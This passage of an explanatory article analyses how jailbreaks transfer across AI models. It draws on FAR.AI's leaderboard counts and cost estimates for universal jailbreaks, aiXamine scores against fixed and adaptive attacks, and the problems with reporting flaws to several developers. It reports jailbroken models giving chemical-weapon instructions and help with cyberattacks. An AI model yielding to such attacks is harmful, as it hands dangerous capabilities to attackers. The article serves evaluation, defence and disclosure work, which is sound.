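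The researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests in that subject. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
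|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes this as a more than hundredfold spread in cost. The $58 is an average over the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5, but the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because FAR.AI found no jailbreaks on the two strongest models. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate all 1,000 would fail only about 5% of the time. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into a cost. A model that nobody could ever jailbreak would have received a similar figure, so the true gap may be far more than a hundredfold. The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

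The launch post also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The automated judge's high miss rate in biology may be part of the reason. If the judge missed a third of successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Still, ten expert attacks passed that threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

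FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try other models until one complies, unless they give up or attract attention first. For an attacker who can choose between models,

cost of getting help with a task = lowest jailbreak cost among the reachable models that can do the task

An average over models can hide this cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* includes a second set of estimates, for an attacker who screens each attack on a few requests before paying for a full test. In chemistry, the estimates are $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 for each of the other two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the average is at least $7,200. If those last two models became ten times as expensive to jailbreak, the average would rise to about $71,000, but an attacker who could use any of the four would still pay $102. Even a perfect fix for Grok 4.5 would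 raise that price only to $307.

The weakest model can change within months. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 the lowest score on its security index, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. A later edition, in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31. However, a safer new version doesn't stop an attacker who can still use the old one. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but that protects people only if Grok 4.3 is no longer available.

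### When one model matters most

The cheapest model is a good substitute for the others only if its help is equally useful. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but didn't directly assess whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker.

On difficult tasks, the gap between models can be large. In tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*), so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol didn't. An attacker who needs Astra's level of skill gains nothing from a jailbreak that works on Sol and ten weaker models. An attack on Astra alone could do more harm. It may also be harder to find, because OpenAI says, based on its own tests and those of outside testers, that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

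When the attacker's task is easy, an attack on the most capable model matters less. It adds little to what attackers can do if weaker models already give the same help, as Anthropic argued in the Fable 5 dispute. An attack on a less capable model can matter a lot if every other suitable model is hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so an easy one on any of them would have been important.

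FAR.AI ranked only closed models, so an attacker's cheapest option may not be on the leaderboard. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of its harmful test requests. An attacker who can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards has little need for a new jailbreak prompt.

This applies even to open-weight models that resist prompt attacks well. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, gives the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B 99.46 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, slightly above the closed Claude 4.5 at 98.46. But Qwen's score doesn't indicate how the model would behave after an attacker retrained it. Prompt attacks still matter against hosted products and when attackers lack the hardware or skill to retrain a model.

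### What an attack reveals about models

When one attack works on several models, they may share a weakness, in which case a defence developed for one might also protect the others. But the models may simply all be easy to attack.

Even if many attacks work on two models, that isn't necessarily evidence that the models share a weakness. In FAR.AI's results, 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 (385 + 231 − 500) must have been universal on both. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 178 attacks (500 × 0.77 × 0.462) to be universal on both. An overlap far above 178 would be more interesting, although it might only mean that some attacks are better than others on every model.

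To test what each technique contributes, FAR.AI compared the success rates of attacks with and without it. It found that some techniques raised the rate on both models and in every subject, while the effects of others varied. A consistent increase is better evidence of a common weakness than a count of successful prompts, because the comparison accounts for how easy each model is to attack in general.

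Even then, the weakness may be specific to models without certain defences. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination, and FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every type of attack that worked. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have only the lack of those defences in common. Similarly, an attack that works on five versions of one model may exploit a single flaw that the developer carried over from one version to the next.

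An attack that works on only one model can be easier to learn from, because researchers can look for what makes that model different. In Jain and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble protecting an earlier user's password, which gives Anthropic a specific problem to investigate. A long list of prompts that work on every model could leave a developer with no idea where to start.

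Results for different types of attack can also help locate a flaw. In *aiXamine*'s tests, Claude 3.5 scored 99.07 on a set of attacks called Jailbroken but only 71.55 on another called Cipher. Claude 4.5 scored 99.88 on Cipher, so the weakness had largely disappeared, although the scores don't show what Anthropic changed.

Success rates alone don't show whether two models share a flaw. To find out, researchers would need to identify the suspected cause, correct it in both models and check whether the attack stops working. If the correction stops the attack on only one model, the attack probably works on the other for a different reason.

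### Why an adapted attack is a harder test

A transferred attack may fail because the target model's defences are good, because the attack relies on a peculiarity of the source model, or because the provider has blocked that particular prompt. FAR.AI expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch widely circulated ones, so it wrote new versions of the underlying techniques. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target's defences would stop an attacker who had studied them.

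An attack that adapts to the target's replies is a stricter test than a fixed one. The scores from *aiXamine* show how much this can matter. Jailbroken and Cipher are sets of fixed attacks, while PAIR adapts its prompts. A higher score means the model resisted more often.

| Model | Jailbroken | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.00 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96.00 |
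| GPT-5 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75.00 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.10 | 97.12 | 38.00 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 20.00 |

Grok 4.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on both sets of fixed attacks, but 37 points lower against PAIR. The overall score is a plain average of the three columns, so the fixed attacks have two thirds of the weight, and Gemini 3 gets 70.35 despite its poor result against PAIR.

A high score against PAIR doesn't prove robustness either, because a more skilled or persistent attacker might succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found near-zero success rates.

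FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because running a separate search for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. It expected these attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged in a podcast interview that the leaderboard wasn't the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's account, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore evidence of resistance only to these 1,500 attacks. Five days after the leaderboard launched, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

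A successful transfer is much stronger evidence about a defence than a failed one. If an attack works without adjustment, the defence has failed a relatively easy test, because a skilled attacker who could adapt the attack would normally do at least as well. But adaptation makes a test harder only if the method is good, and Wu and colleagues' direct attacks often did worse than their transferred ones.

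Evaluators should also report how much effort an adapted attack took. The AISI talk by Davies describes attempts on advanced models that all eventually succeeded, so recording only success or failure would show no progress. But according to FAR.AI's summary of the talk, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Testing an old prompt on ten more models would have missed that improvement.

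### Telling every affected company

A researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models needs to warn all of them, because a fix by one doesn't protect the others' users. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) presents a call by 34 authors for better protection for outside researchers and a coordinated way to report flaws.

Reporting arrangements were still fragmented a year later. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Eight had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but recipients didn't share reports by default, so the person who found a flaw had to contact each affected company. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified flaws differently, so a researcher couldn't send the same form to everyone.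 *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Futurism reports that the researchers Fire and Rokach warned the developers of several leading models about one jailbreak. Some didn't respond, and others said it fell outside their bug bounty programmes.

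OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements can keep findings secret indefinitely, even after a fix, and don't clearly allow researchers to warn other companies. The agreements are most harmful when an attack transfers, because a researcher who reports it to one company may lose the right to tell another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though they have an interest in playing down serious failures.

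Both authors search for jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they have a stake in how companies treat outside researchers. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working attack before it is fixed could help criminals. Under their proposal, researchers would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but could warn governments and other affected companies. They could also describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period.

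Google explains its policy by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, which let them flag a particular reply but not explain the method behind it. Anthropic's quick fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak partly supports them, although it also blocked harmless requests, which shows that such a fix can create problems that take longer to resolve.

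Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking addresses several of the objections. It invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only hacking, so a researcher with a biology jailbreak that affects several companies still faces the older rules.

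Another way to reduce the burden is to let researchers prepare one report for all recipients. FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, is a free tool that suggests recipients based on the flaw and prepares a report for all of them. It was still a demonstration at launch, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has handled software flaws that affect several companies. Carnegie Mellon University, where the centre is based, says its experts will review these reports and arrange disclosure to affected companies where they think it is warranted. They can also examine whether a flaw affects other platforms, which would help researchers who have tested only one or two.

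Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company at once and set a limited period of secrecy. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share information, but the essay calls on them to use it more and publish how often they do.

A central organisation would still have to decide how long to keep an attack secret when some companies fix it faster than others. Waiting for the last company lets one slow developer delay publication for everyone. A fixed publication date puts users of the slowest company's model at risk, but it gives companies a stronger reason to act quickly, and the organisation could reduce the risk by publishing only a general description.

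### Which results support which claims?

| Result | Claim it bears on | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on many closed models | More harm is possible | Well, if it gives attackers cheaper or more lasting access to a useful ability |
| Hidden instructions work on many AI assistants | More harm is possible | Well, because more users are at risk |
| A jailbreak works only on the most capable model | More harm is possible | Very well, if nothing else available gives the same help |
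| A prompt works on an open-weight model that attackers can retrain | More harm is possible | Poorly, unless the target is a hosted product or attackers can't retrain the model |
| A technique raises success rates on unrelated models with good defences | Researchers learn about a shared weakness | Well, especially if the same correction works on each model |
| An attack works on several weak or closely related models | Researchers learn about a shared weakness | Poorly, because the models may just be easy to attack or have inherited one flaw |
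| An attack works on one model but not on similar ones | Researchers learn about a specific flaw | Well, if they can identify the difference that matters |
| An attack developed elsewhere fails on a model | A defence has passed a hard test | Poorly, because an adapted attack might work |
| Skilled attackers adapt their attacks to a model and still fail | A defence has passed a hard test | Well, for the methods, time and money that they used |
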